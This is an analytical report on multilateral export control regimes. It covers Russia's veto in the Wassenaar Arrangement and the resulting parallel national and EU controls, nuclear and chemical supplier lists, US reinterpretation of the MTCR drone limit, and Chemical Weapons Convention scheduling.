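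That evidence is fairly strong. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says that a Russian veto prevented agreement on several additions to the list. It also reports that a growing number of states, and the EU, adopted controls on items that members had proposed and discussed within Wassenaar. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) blames Russia's behaviour after its invasion of Ukraine for the small number of changes that the supplier regimes made in 2024.

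The blocked items are mainly quantum computers (and the cooling systems and components they depend on), equipment and materials for making advanced semiconductors, and some advanced chips. Certain metal 3D printers also seem to be among the blocked items, since they appear in the same national lists.

Controls on gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use in their most advanced products, allow a comparison from before and after the invasion. In December 2021, two months before the invasion, members agreed to control software for designing chips with these transistors. The EU added the know-how for developing and producing the same chips to its list only in 2025, among the entries that Wassenaar had not adopted. The war may not explain the whole difference, because other things also changed over those years, including how much governments worried about China's chip industry.

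Russia has used its veto selectively. Members adopted controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion in 2022, and the 2024 plenary added the entries on sub-orbital craft and metal powders. The lawyer Helder (2025) therefore overstates the pattern in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* by writing that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" since 2022. Russia may accept changes that do it little harm, or that it wants for its own reasons, while blocking those that would help other members restrict leading technologies.

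According to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, similarly argued that Russia values membership for its international status and for the chance to make sure that the regime "is not directed against it".

### Matching controls outside the regime

The common lists are a minimum, so a government can still adopt a blocked proposal in its own national law. In 2023 Spain added quantum computers and other emerging technologies to its controls, and Japan and the Netherlands restricted semiconductor manufacturing equipment. France, Britain, Italy and Canada introduced new national controls in 2024. New Zealand introduced its own in October 2025, covering materials processing, electronics and computers.

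The veto had blocked a common decision, so governments adopted these controls separately, but they had plainly worked from shared drafts. Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada all set their controls on quantum computers to start at 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), combined with a limit on the error rate. Five governments are very unlikely to have chosen the same number independently.

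The US followed in September 2024 with an interim final rule on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, gate-all-around technology and metal 3D printing. The rule's licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, lets companies ship many of the newly controlled items without an individual licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The Commerce Department publishes a table of which countries qualify for which items and updates it as others adopt matching rules.

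This exception partly substitutes for a consensus decision. A country that matches the US controls gets easier trade, while one that doesn't still faces licence applications. Nobody can veto another country's participation. Its weakness is that the US alone decides whose controls are equivalent and can change the conditions by changing its own rule. Countries seeking the exception must largely accept the US text, without the formal say that Wassenaar members have in the text of each entry.

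Matching lists can also diverge, because each government has its own legal procedure and timetable, and no Experts Group meets to keep the numbers the same. In 2025 Britain had to adjust the technical parameters of an entry it had introduced by itself in April 2024. It did so in the order that also adopted routine Wassenaar changes to the military list, according to the UK government's *NTE 2025/13* (2025). Every other country with a similar entry would have to decide separately whether to make the same adjustment.

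Divergence was a particular problem for the EU, which has a single market and a common dual-use list. If the Netherlands controls a machine and a neighbour does not, a company may be able to export it freely from the neighbour.

### The EU list update of September 2025

EU law lets the Commission amend the dual-use list by delegated act, without reopening the regulation. Article 17(1) requires changes to conform to the obligations and commitments that member states have accepted as members of the export control regimes or through treaties. Until 2025 the Commission had used this power to copy changes that the regimes had adopted, so a Russian veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement also kept an item off the EU list.

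In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission looked for a way to add items that most members of a regime supported but a few had blocked. On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission's solution was to treat these as commitments within the meaning of Article 17, although the Arrangement had not added the items to its own list.

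The Commission reinterpreted the regulation without changing its text. The regulation refers to commitments that states have accepted as members of a regime, which a reader could easily take to mean commitments the regime itself has agreed. The Commission read it as also covering promises that some members make among themselves. An exporter who lost a licence could challenge that reading in court. The reading is also odd for Cyprus, which belongs to the EU but not to the Arrangement, so it can't have accepted anything as a Wassenaar member.

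The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025. It entered into force on 15 November, the day after publication and less than six months after the member states had reported their commitments. The blocked items have their own numbers, the "500 series". Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes them as the first items on the EU list that the regimes had not agreed. The official summary of the update shows 23 new entries and sub-entries with 500-series numbers, 18 of them in electronics. They include:

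- quantum computers, with cryogenic cooling systems and equipment for testing chips at very low temperatures
- lithography, etching and deposition equipment for making chips
- masks and pellicles (protective films) for extreme ultraviolet lithography
- certain integrated circuits, and computers that contain them
- additive manufacturing equipment

The EU kept the old APP limit for scientific machines and added a separate entry for computers that contain listed chips, which deals with the problem that the APP limit could not. If the consensus rule had been working, the Experts Group might well have done the same.

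Stratfor's *EU* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the Commission had acted "unilaterally". That is accurate with regard to Wassenaar, but less so within the EU, because all 27 governments had accepted the controls first and Parliament and the Council could have objected to the act. Russia no longer has a say, but if the Commission can use this route only when every member state agrees, any one of the 27 governments could still block an addition, compared with any one of 42 countries in Wassenaar.

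The Commission used the same route a year later, in September 2026, to adopt another update, which combined the regimes' 2025 decisions with further commitments that member states had accepted. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists equipment for inspecting extreme ultraviolet masks, machines for cleaning single wafers and some advanced computing chips among the additions. The update was to take effect on publication, after a two-month scrutiny period.

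### Whether to continue without Russia

Some officials and analysts have proposed a "Wassenaar minus one", in which the other 41 members would carry on without Russia. According to the CSIS analysis, US and EU officials at a joint trade and technology meeting in January 2024 considered excluding Russia from the Arrangement or continuing the work without it.

The argument for doing so is that a group set up to coordinate controls on military technology gives a veto to Russia, a country most of its members are trying to keep such technology from. Members proposing a new entry have to tell Russian officials which technologies worry them, and Russia can then block the entry. Russia also appears to block the topics that matter most, such as quantum computers, so counting the changes that still pass, like an update on paragliders, gives too favourable an impression.

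Expelling Russia looks almost impossible under the present rules, because it would need consensus and Russia would not vote for its own removal. The other members could leave together and found a new body, but each would have to choose to do so. Several, including India, Türkiye and South Africa, have kept closer relations with Moscow than the US and its allies have. The new body might therefore lack other current members besides Russia, and those countries might feel less obliged to follow its lists.

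SIPRI gives reasons for keeping the regime. In 2025 members could still make incremental updates and continue technical discussions, and SIPRI saw no significant effort to dismantle the existing instruments. Some of this work is routine maintenance, but it is useful because licensing officers and exporters depend on definitions that mean the same thing in 42 countries, and the numerical limits for lasers and oscilloscopes need revising as products improve.

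The lists also influence countries outside the group. Molnár, who heads the secretariat, calls them "a global standard" and reports that the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. His position gives him a reason to say so, but the EU does build its own list on them, and any country can copy them for free. A rival group would need years to gain the same following. However, a country that copies the Wassenaar list misses the blocked items. It gets no control on quantum computers, for example, because that entry exists only in national and EU lists.

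Removing Russia would not make the process fast either. SIPRI notes that members often take a long time to agree on additions even without a Russian veto. The remaining 41 members would still meet in plenary only once a year, and each would have a veto if they kept the consensus rule. A new body with majority voting would solve more of the problem, but it would have to either require some governments to introduce controls they had opposed or let them opt out.

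The parallel controls already provide much of what a smaller group would offer, and their supporters did not have to expel anyone or abandon the shared list. A formal break is therefore hard to justify on present evidence. However, the parallel controls lack an institution to propose changes to the 34-qubit limit as quantum computers improve, compare the evidence, and get a dozen or more governments to adopt the same new figure at roughly the same time. The EU can now do this for its 27 members, but coordination among the EU, the US, Japan, Britain and the others depends on informal contacts and on the US table of qualifying countries. A modest standing group of experts from these governments could take on this work while they all remained in Wassenaar, and could offer its list entries to the full membership if Russia ever stopped objecting.

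## Supplier lists for nuclear, chemical and biological items

Three other supplier groups decide by consensus, as the Wassenaar Arrangement does, and all three have changed their lists since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) cover nuclear exports, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones. Russia belongs to both nuclear groups but not to the Australia Group, so comparing the three helps show how far Russia's veto explains the deadlock at Wassenaar.

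### "Especially designed or prepared"

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets its parties supply certain nuclear goods to countries without nuclear weapons only under *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections with which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article III.2 applies this condition to nuclear material and to anything "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material, which means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". A complete enrichment plant clearly qualifies, but a company that makes valves or pumps might not be sure whether its products do.

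Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on which nuclear exports should require safeguards. According to a paper by the Zangger Committee (2026), they kept the group informal and agreed that its decisions would not be legally binding. In 1972 they reached consensus on two memoranda, one listing nuclear material and the other equipment. Each government then declared that it would apply the memoranda through its own export law, and most wrote to the IAEA to say so. In September 1974 the IAEA sent these letters to all its members as an *information circular*, which does not need the members' approval. The memoranda became known as the "trigger list" because exporting a listed item triggers the requirement for safeguards.

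An annex describes the equipment in detail, and the committee revises the annex by consensus through what it calls clarifications. It has done so 13 times since 1978, not counting a 2009 correction of minor errors. In 1984 it added detail on gas centrifuges, which had improved greatly over the previous decade. The largest expansion, in 1994, added equipment for several other enrichment methods, including laser and electromagnetic separation. None of these changes needed a vote or ratification by the NPT's parties, because formally the committee was only explaining words that the parties had already accepted.

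This works only while members believe a new item fits the treaty's wording. In 1978 Belgium, Italy and Switzerland thought plants for making heavy water, which some reactors need to run, fell outside Article III.2. They considered the new entry an implicit modification of the treaty, according to a history of the committee reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016). The entry went ahead, but the three governments said they would apply it under their NSG commitments, which do not depend on the treaty's wording.

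The committee's reading also has limited legal weight. The committee has 39 members, while the NPT has about 190 parties, so its list is not the kind of agreement among all the parties that the Vienna Convention's rule on interpretation describes. The NPT's review conferences have given the list some wider support. The 1985 conference's final document indicated that improvements to the trigger list should take account of advances in technology, though it did not name the committee.

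### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using technology that other countries had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier states began meeting in London. They included the Soviet Union and France, although France had not yet joined the NPT. In 1978 they published guidelines with a trigger list similar to the Zangger Committee's. The group now has 48 participating governments, including Russia and China. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) contains the group's account of its history and rules.

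The NSG trigger list covers nuclear material, reactors, and plants and equipment for work such as enrichment and reprocessing, together with the related technology. Since 1992, members have supplied these items to a country without nuclear weapons only if it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not just those that use the import. They made an exception for India in 2008.

The dual-use list also dates from 1992. An NPT party, evidently Iraq, had bought ordinary industrial goods that no nuclear list covered and used them to build trigger-list equipment. The new list began with about 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. Listed goods need an export licence, and if one member has refused a sale, another must consult it before approving that sale.

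The trigger list accommodates new technology more easily than the dual-use list. It is illustrative, so it can cover a newly invented centrifuge part before anyone has written an entry for it, provided the part is especially designed for nuclear use. The dual-use list is definitive. Its entries use narrow technical descriptions, and members include only items that are both "significant" and "controllable". A new machine tool therefore stays off the list until all 48 governments agree on an entry. Members reduced this gap in 2004 with a *catch-all* rule, which gives governments a basis for controlling unlisted items that may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme. The rule helps only if a licensing officer already suspects the buyer.

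### How a nuclear entry changes

The NSG's Consultative Group, which meets between the annual plenaries, refers technical questions to a Technical Experts Group of nuclear scientists and practitioners. According to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), the experts mainly draft entries for newly developed items, but they also discuss removing items that have become too widely available to control. They send their recommendations to the Consultative Group, and the plenary decides by consensus.

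Members can also act between sessions. The NSG adopted a decision in December 2009 by "silent approval", according to a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods. Under such a procedure, a proposal passes unless any member government objects before a deadline.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group posts agreed changes on its website after each plenary. Every three years it sends a consolidated version to the IAEA, which publishes it as an information circular but does not decide its content. According to a presentation by the group (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), each government chooses whether to implement changes after the annual notice or wait for the circular. The circulars of 21 April 2026 contained decisions going back to the plenary of July 2023, so two governments could both have followed the group's practice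 and applied the same change almost three years apart.

In 2010 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that their ordinary procedure was not enough and began a fundamental review of both lists, which took technical experts three years. The group's *Public Statement* (2013) reports that the Prague plenary adopted 28 amendments and asked the IAEA to publish all 54 from the review, so members had already agreed on 26 before Prague. At that plenary they also created the Technical Experts Group, a standing body to carry out later reviews.

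Recent changes have been smaller. *The multilateral export control regimes*, by Brockmann and Héau, reports that in 2023 members expanded the trigger list to include three processes for making or upgrading heavy water. They also limited the controls on heavy water, deuterium and nuclear-grade graphite to exports for use in reactors, and narrowed a dual-use entry on catalysts. The 2025 plenary changed the entry on turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand, so that its temperature range matched how the machines operate.

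The Zangger Committee made the same change for heavy water and deuterium in November 2025, 28 months after the NSG. All 39 of its members also belong to the NSG, so they had already agreed to the change there, and in 2007 the committee had adopted procedures to make matching the two trigger lists easier. The delay was therefore probably due more to low urgency than to any dispute.

### The Australia Group's lists

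In 1984 a UN investigation found that chemical weapons used in the Iran-Iraq War had been made with chemicals and equipment from several Western states. Australia brought suppliers together the following year. The Australia Group now consists of 42 countries and the EU, which has full voting rights. Australia permanently chairs the group and provides a small secretariat.

The Australia Group's lists cover *precursors* (chemicals that could be used to make a weapon), pathogens and toxins, and manufacturing equipment. According to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*, the precursor list grew from a voluntary "warning list" of 50 chemicals in 1989 to more than 89. Members agreed in 1991 to control all 50 worldwide, and adopted an equipment list that December. Many precursors have ordinary industrial uses, so exporters can still sell them but usually need a licence.

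The Australia Group's annual plenary can change the lists by consensus. Participants also hold technical meetings between plenaries and can adopt recommendations from those meetings by silent approval. They added diethylamine, a common industrial chemical, this way after a February 2015 meeting recommended it, according to International Trade Compliance Update's *US BIS amends EAR to implement 2015 Australia Group decisions and understandings* (2016).

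### Listing the Novichok precursors

On 4 March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian intelligence officer in Salisbury, England. At their plenary in June 2019, Australia Group participants agreed to hold an extra meeting before the next plenary, partly to discuss listing Novichok precursors. In November 2019, before that meeting took place, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the agents themselves to the treaty's schedules.

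The participants met in Bratislava on 6 February 2020. On 28 February the chair announced that they had agreed to add the precursors, and presented the decision as a complement to the treaty listing (Australia Group, 2020). They seem to have settled at least part of the decision in writing after the meeting, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) refers both to decisions made in Bratislava and to others adopted later under the silence procedure.

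The group therefore listed the precursors less than nine months after agreeing to discuss them, without having to wait for its June plenary, which the pandemic then forced it to cancel. The US rule took effect on 17 June 2020. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Adds Australia Group Decisions to Commerce Control List* (2020), the rule added 24 precursor chemicals and certain single-use chambers for growing microorganisms to the US control list.

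However, the listing took almost two years from the attack. The slow part came before the formal procedure began, when governments had to decide whether to list the chemicals.

The group has kept changing its lists since the invasion of Ukraine. In 2023 it added another precursor, dipropylamine, and put a minimum detection limit in its entry on toxic gas monitors. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan reports further list updates, apparently made at the June 2026 plenary.

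### Why these groups can still agree

The Australia Group's membership is the obvious explanation for its ability to list the Novichok precursors. Russia, which Britain had blamed for the Salisbury attack, is not a member and so could not have vetoed the listing. The members include countries with different foreign policies, such as India, Türkiye and Mexico, but none is at war with a country that the others are arming.

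The NSG shows that Russian membership does not by itself stop all changes. Members agreed on list changes in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*), and on more in 2023 and 2025. But in both 2022 and 2023 they could not agree on a public statement about their plenary. The group has also admitted no new members since 2013, despite years of lobbying by India. Every member can veto any of these decisions, but a temperature limit for turboexpanders is much less contentious than admitting India.

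Even so, Russia may have blocked some nuclear items. SIPRI wrote in June 2026 that Russia had been vetoing new list items in the NSG, Wassenaar and the missile regime. It gave examples only for Wassenaar, and NSG meetings are confidential too. An earlier SIPRI summary found that the three regimes that include Russia had difficulty adopting new control list categories but could still make incremental updates.

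If that explanation is right, the NSG and Wassenaar have much the same problem, but it does less damage in the NSG because members have fewer new kinds of item to add. Some indirect evidence supports this. The items that Russia blocked at Wassenaar reappeared in national lists and in the EU's 500 series. If Russia had also blocked important nuclear items, some of them would probably have appeared there too, but the main entries in the 500 series concern computing, chipmaking and 3D printing.

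Settled science helps mainly because members need to add fewer new entries. Uranium can be enriched in a limited number of practical ways, and the Zangger Committee had listed equipment for most of them by 1994. Since then experts have mostly refined descriptions and numbers. But unsettled science does not explain the Wassenaar deadlock, since several governments agreed on a limit for quantum computers once they no longer needed Russia's consent. The Australia Group also still updates its lists, even though biology is changing quickly.

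The members' interests probably matter more. Russia exports reactors and has nuclear weapons, so it gains from rules that stop other countries from acquiring such weapons. *Russia and the Global Nuclear Order* (Grajewski 2024) finds that since the invasion Russia has reinforced its role in nuclear institutions while contesting Western interpretations of their rules. At Wassenaar, by contrast, many of the proposed controls concern technology that other members want to keep from Russia.

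A supplier group can reach agreement more easily by leaving out states that might object, but it then has less influence over those states' exports. China applied to join the Australia Group in the 2000s, but its application stalled over members' concerns about its proliferation record, and it later lost interest. The participants can therefore agree to control a precursor without the consent of China, the world's largest chemical producer, but they have no commitment from China to control it too. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) describes the group's lists as de facto international standards. Outside states can adopt them voluntarily, as Albania and Montenegro formally did in October 2025. Adoption by smaller countries would do little to make up for China's absence if China makes the chemical in large quantities.

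## The missile regime's fixed range and payload limit

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) also works by consensus, and its members regularly revise the details of its control list. But they have never changed its central limit, which dates from the 1980s. The strictest controls apply to any missile, rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. When large drones exceeded that limit, the US asked the other members to relax the rule for slower ones. They did not agree, so the US changed how it applied the rule to its own exports.

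France, West Germany, Italy, Britain and the US began talks on missile exports in 1983, and Canada and Japan joined later. According to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, an interim agreement in 1985 defined a nuclear-capable missile as one that could carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The seven governments announced the regime in April 1987. People usually explain the figures by saying that a simple early nuclear warhead weighed about 500 kg, and that 300 km was about the shortest distance that mattered between rivals in a compact region. The regime, which is not a treaty, now has 35 members, including Russia.

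### The strong presumption of denial

The regime's list, called the annex, has two categories. Category I contains complete systems above the limit, their major subsystems (such as rocket stages and engines), and the facilities for producing them. Category II contains less sensitive parts and materials, along with complete drones that can fly at least 300 km regardless of payload. Governments have more freedom to approve Category II exports.

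MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* call for "a strong presumption to deny" Category I transfers, whatever their purpose. A government may approve one "only on rare occasions". It must first obtain binding promises from the buyer's government about use and resale, and it takes responsibility for making sure the buyer keeps to the stated use. The only outright ban covers production facilities. The guidelines leave each decision to "the sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government, so no other member can veto a sale.

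The presumption also applies to any missile, however small, that a government believes is meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This partly makes up for a weakness in the 500 kg figure, since a chemical or biological payload can be much lighter than an early nuclear warhead.

### Trading range for payload

An aircraft that carries less payload can carry more fuel, so its range depends on its load. Officials therefore have to ask what a system could do, not just what its manufacturer advertises. Suppose a drone can lift 700 kg of payload and fuel combined, and flies 2 km on each kilogram of fuel:

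Range in km = 2 × (700 − payload in kg)

The drone belongs in Category I, although its advertised payload of 300 kg and range of 800 km seem to put it below the limit. An owner could replace 200 kg of fuel with payload, and the drone would then carry 500 kg for 400 km.

If the drone could lift only 600 kg of payload and fuel combined, it would carry 300 kg for 600 km but 500 kg for only 200 km, which would put it in Category II. The trade-off is less exact in real aircraft, because fuel use changes with weight, and tank size and airframe strength limit how much an owner can swap between payload and fuel. A licensing officer needs the design data to settle a close case.

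The regime measures range as one-way distance, so a surveillance drone that circles for many hours and returns counts as having a very long range, even if its operators never send it far from base.

### Why large drones counted as missiles

The guidelines cover unmanned aircraft but not manned ones, and the regime's handbook, MTCR (2017), includes reconnaissance drones in Category I if they exceed the limit. This had little effect in the 1980s, when few drones could carry 500 kg. It now affects the MQ-9 Reaper, a US-made surveillance and strike drone that carries more than 1,500 kg but flies at less than 500 km/h. An F-16 fighter carries several times as much and flies several times as fast, but the regime does not cover it because it has a pilot.

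There was some reason to treat drones as missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), experts have worried for at least 25 years that hostile states could convert drones into cruise missiles or use them to spread chemical or biological agents, though reports by the research organisation RAND in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk. A slow drone is also easier to shoot down than a cruise missile, a difference that range and payload alone do not capture.

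### The failed speed proposals

The US presented a paper on drone exports at the 2017 plenary and made a formal proposal at a meeting of technical experts in March 2018. Under the proposal, members would have treated Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II. The change would not have applied to cruise missiles, however slow, or to production facilities. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, gives the official American account in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*.

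The new criterion needed its own definitions. The proposal defined "cruise missile", which the annex did not, and set out how to determine a drone's speed. Exporters would have used the maximum safe speed from existing airworthiness standards, assuming no wind.

Members discussed the proposal at five meetings of technical experts, two meetings of a policy forum and two plenaries. The US lowered the proposed limit to 700 km/h, to leave a wider gap below the speed of known cruise missiles, and excluded stealth drones. Ford says many members supported the proposal, but after more than two years it still lacked consensus. He blames "foot-dragging by some" and refers to "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist", which probably means Russia. But Ford was promoting the proposal and the meetings were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Russia was the only obstacle.

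Other objections were unrelated to rivalry. In February 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that relaxing the rule for drones could later justify relaxing it for conventionally armed missiles, which armies also use in ordinary wars. The Congressional Research Service notes that faster delivery vehicles are widely regarded as more effective, but finds it unclear how a speed criterion would affect proliferation.

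Members could still agree on other changes. According to NTI, they added a rocket propellant to the annex in 2018 and revised entries on engines in 2019. An update in April 2024 changed only a technical note on iron alloys. As in the nuclear group, members reached consensus more easily on details than on a change with large commercial and political effects.

### The American decision of July 2020

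On 24 July 2020 the White House announced that the president would "invoke our national discretion" to treat Category I drones that cannot exceed 800 km/h as Category II. This speed was the original US figure, to which the US had now returned. Ford explains that the national policy excluded cruise missiles anyway, so the wider gap was unnecessary.

The decision left the annex as it was. In US regulations, it changed only the standard of review, from a strong presumption of denial to case-by-case assessment. The affected drones stayed on the control list and still needed a licence for every destination except Canada, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *UAV Policy Update*. The bureau put the change into its regulations on 12 January 2021, less than six months after the announcement, and the Biden administration kept the policy.

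In November 2020 the State Department approved a possible sale of four MQ-9B drones, a newer version of the Reaper, to Taiwan, which is not a member of the regime. But the new policy did not open the market to everyone. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that the United Arab Emirates and Eastern European countries had struggled to buy the best American drones.

### The memorandum of January 2025

President Biden signed a further policy on 3 January 2025, in his last weeks in office. It took effect immediately, but the government announced it on 7 January without having released the full text, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) describes the main points.

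The memorandum went well beyond slow drones, allowing more flexible review of certain Category I missiles, drones and space launch vehicles for "certain partners with strong export control systems". The US would still generally refuse to support Category I military missile programmes in countries outside the regime, and it would not export complete production facilities with everything needed to make a Category I system independently. That restriction seems narrower than the guidelines' ban on all Category I production facilities, though Van Diepen, in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, reads the memorandum as reaffirming the full ban.

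In Van Diepen's reading, the new policy departs from the one in force since 1993 by apparently ending a US prohibition on all Category I exports to non-members and by allowing the US to help some of them build space launch vehicles. Launch vehicles and ballistic missiles use much the same technology, and Western governments have cited that similarity in opposing space launches by Iran and North Korea. Van Diepen thinks this argument becomes harder to make if the US helps some non-members with launch vehicles but refuses to help with their missiles.

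### The decision of September 2025

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone export requests much as it reviews those for manned fighter aircraft. It would consider each sale under the general US policy on conventional arms transfers, which takes proliferation into account. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the department told congressional committees on 3 September that the change would open new markets. The department presented the policy as an addition to the 2020 decision and the January memorandum.

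The comparison with fighters made the 800 km/h limit much less important, since fighters fly faster. Al-Monitor named Kratos and Anduril, which develop jet-powered combat drones, among the companies that stood to gain. It also reported that the change cleared the way for a sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia, another country outside the regime.

### Sales and rules in 2026

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the US had completed the Saudi sale. In August India signed a contract to lease two MQ-9Bs for its navy, according to IANS's *US welcomes India’s defence contract for MQ-9B drone lease* (2026). But India joined the regime in 2016, and the US had supplied large drones to other members before the 2025 changes. General Atomics had signed MQ-9B deals worth $12 billion by July, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. That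 total includes older contracts, so it does not show how much the new policy added.

The US also relaxed its rules for civil drones, but kept the 1987 range and payload limit. *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), an interim final rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security in January, let companies export certain long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close partners without an individual licence. It excluded any drone that could carry 500 kg for 300 km. The bureau expected the rule to reduce licence applications by only about 30 a year.

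A final rule in August went further. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, drones that can fly for less than three hours and less than 300 km no longer need a licence for most destinations, unless they carry certain sensitive equipment. The licence exception for close partners still has the same range and payload limit. The US therefore still uses the old limit to decide which civil drones need closer review, though it no longer presumes that it should refuse to export military drones above that limit.

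Other members have said little in public about the American changes. The White House invited them in 2020 to adopt the 800 km/h standard, but none appears to have done so formally.

### Whether one member should reinterpret the rule

Defenders of the US approach have a good textual argument. The guidelines leave the decision to each government and set a presumption against export, not a ban. Ford compares this to the presumption of innocence, which evidence can overcome. The US had also made exceptions before. The Congressional Research Service lists Category I drone exports to France, Italy, Germany and the UK, all members of the regime.

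The comparison with criminal law also shows a weakness in the argument. A court overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, whereas the US decided in advance that the presumption of denial would not apply to a whole class of drones. Ford stresses that the US still reviews each sale individually, but those reviews no longer start from a presumption of denial. If the US approves such sales routinely, it will be hard to describe them as "rare occasions".

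The argument that the limit no longer matched the danger is strongest for the 2020 decision, because a slow surveillance drone is a poor substitute for a cruise missile and the US kept the presumption of denial for faster drones. The argument is much weaker for the January 2025 memorandum, which also covered missiles, the systems the limit was designed to restrict. A different argument for that change is that the targeted spread of American missiles and drones would strengthen US allies. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* regards such spread as "part of the solution" for this reason and calls for more radical reform.

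Defenders also argue that American restraint only gave the market to other suppliers, and the Washington Institute (2025) names China and Türkiye among them. Chinese exports support this view. China is outside the regime, though it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and press and expert reports identify it as an exporter of Category I drones. It was selling large armed drones well before 2020, so the US reinterpretation that year cannot have caused those sales.

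Türkiye is a member of the regime. Its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries far less than 500 kg, so Türkiye could sell it widely without breaking the presumption of denial. But it has also sold the Akıncı, which carries more than a tonne, to non-members including Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. These sales show that the presumption had weakened among members too, which supports the case for changing it. They also fit the critics' warning that members would use their national discretion more freely, although there is no public evidence that Türkiye was following the American example.

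Van Diepen is more worried about future sales of missile technology than about drones. If the US can use its discretion to arm its friends, it will find it harder to object when another government does the same for a US adversary, especially if the seller describes the technology as part of a space programme. No clear case has emerged of a government citing the American policy in this way. But Van Diepen's 2018 warning that an exception for drones could lead to one for missiles has partly come true, since the US itself relaxed its rules for certain missiles seven years later. Competition with China and closer defence cooperation with Britain and Australia may have led to that decision even without the drone precedent.

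Reinterpreting the limit was much faster than changing it by consensus, but it did not give the members a new common standard, and a later president could reverse it. Reinterpretation is also better suited to loosening a control than to tightening one. One exporter can increase the supply of large drones by itself, but a stricter American reading to restrict smaller drones would stop only American sales, and buyers could turn to other suppliers.

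## Changing the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds 193 parties, who can add a chemical to its lists without unanimity or ratification. They first changed the lists this way in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents after an attack in England. The nuclear test-ban treaty has a very similar procedure for technical changes, but nobody has been able to use it.

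### The three schedules and what listing triggers

Negotiators chose chemicals for the three schedules by their toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial value, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Schedule 2 chemicals also have peaceful uses, but in smaller quantities than Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses on a large scale. Each schedule lists warfare agents in part A and precursors in part B.

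Schedule 1 chemicals face the tightest limits. A country may make them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. It may transfer them only to another party to the treaty and for the same purposes, and both countries must give advance notice to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. Schedules 2 and 3 impose lighter duties, most of which apply only above set quantities.

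Governments must also declare the facilities that work with Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out the timetable. A government describes a new facility at least 180 days before it opens and agrees with the OPCW on how inspections there will work. Inspectors then visit as soon as possible. Every year the government reports the facility's activities in the past year and those planned for the next. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt.

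The convention sets no deadline for declaring a facility that is already working with a chemical when the parties add that chemical to the schedules. For the Novichoks, OPCW staff chose 2 October 2020, the deadline for governments to report their plans for 2021. A government that had dismantled a facility before the listing took effect did not have to declare it under the new entries. A long notice period therefore helps honest laboratories prepare, but it also gives governments time to dismantle facilities they would otherwise have to declare. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that in April 2018, a month after Britain accused Russia of the attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks were developed.

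### A ban wider than the lists

Under the *general purpose criterion* in Article II, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The schedules only identify chemicals for verification. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the treaty's statement that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

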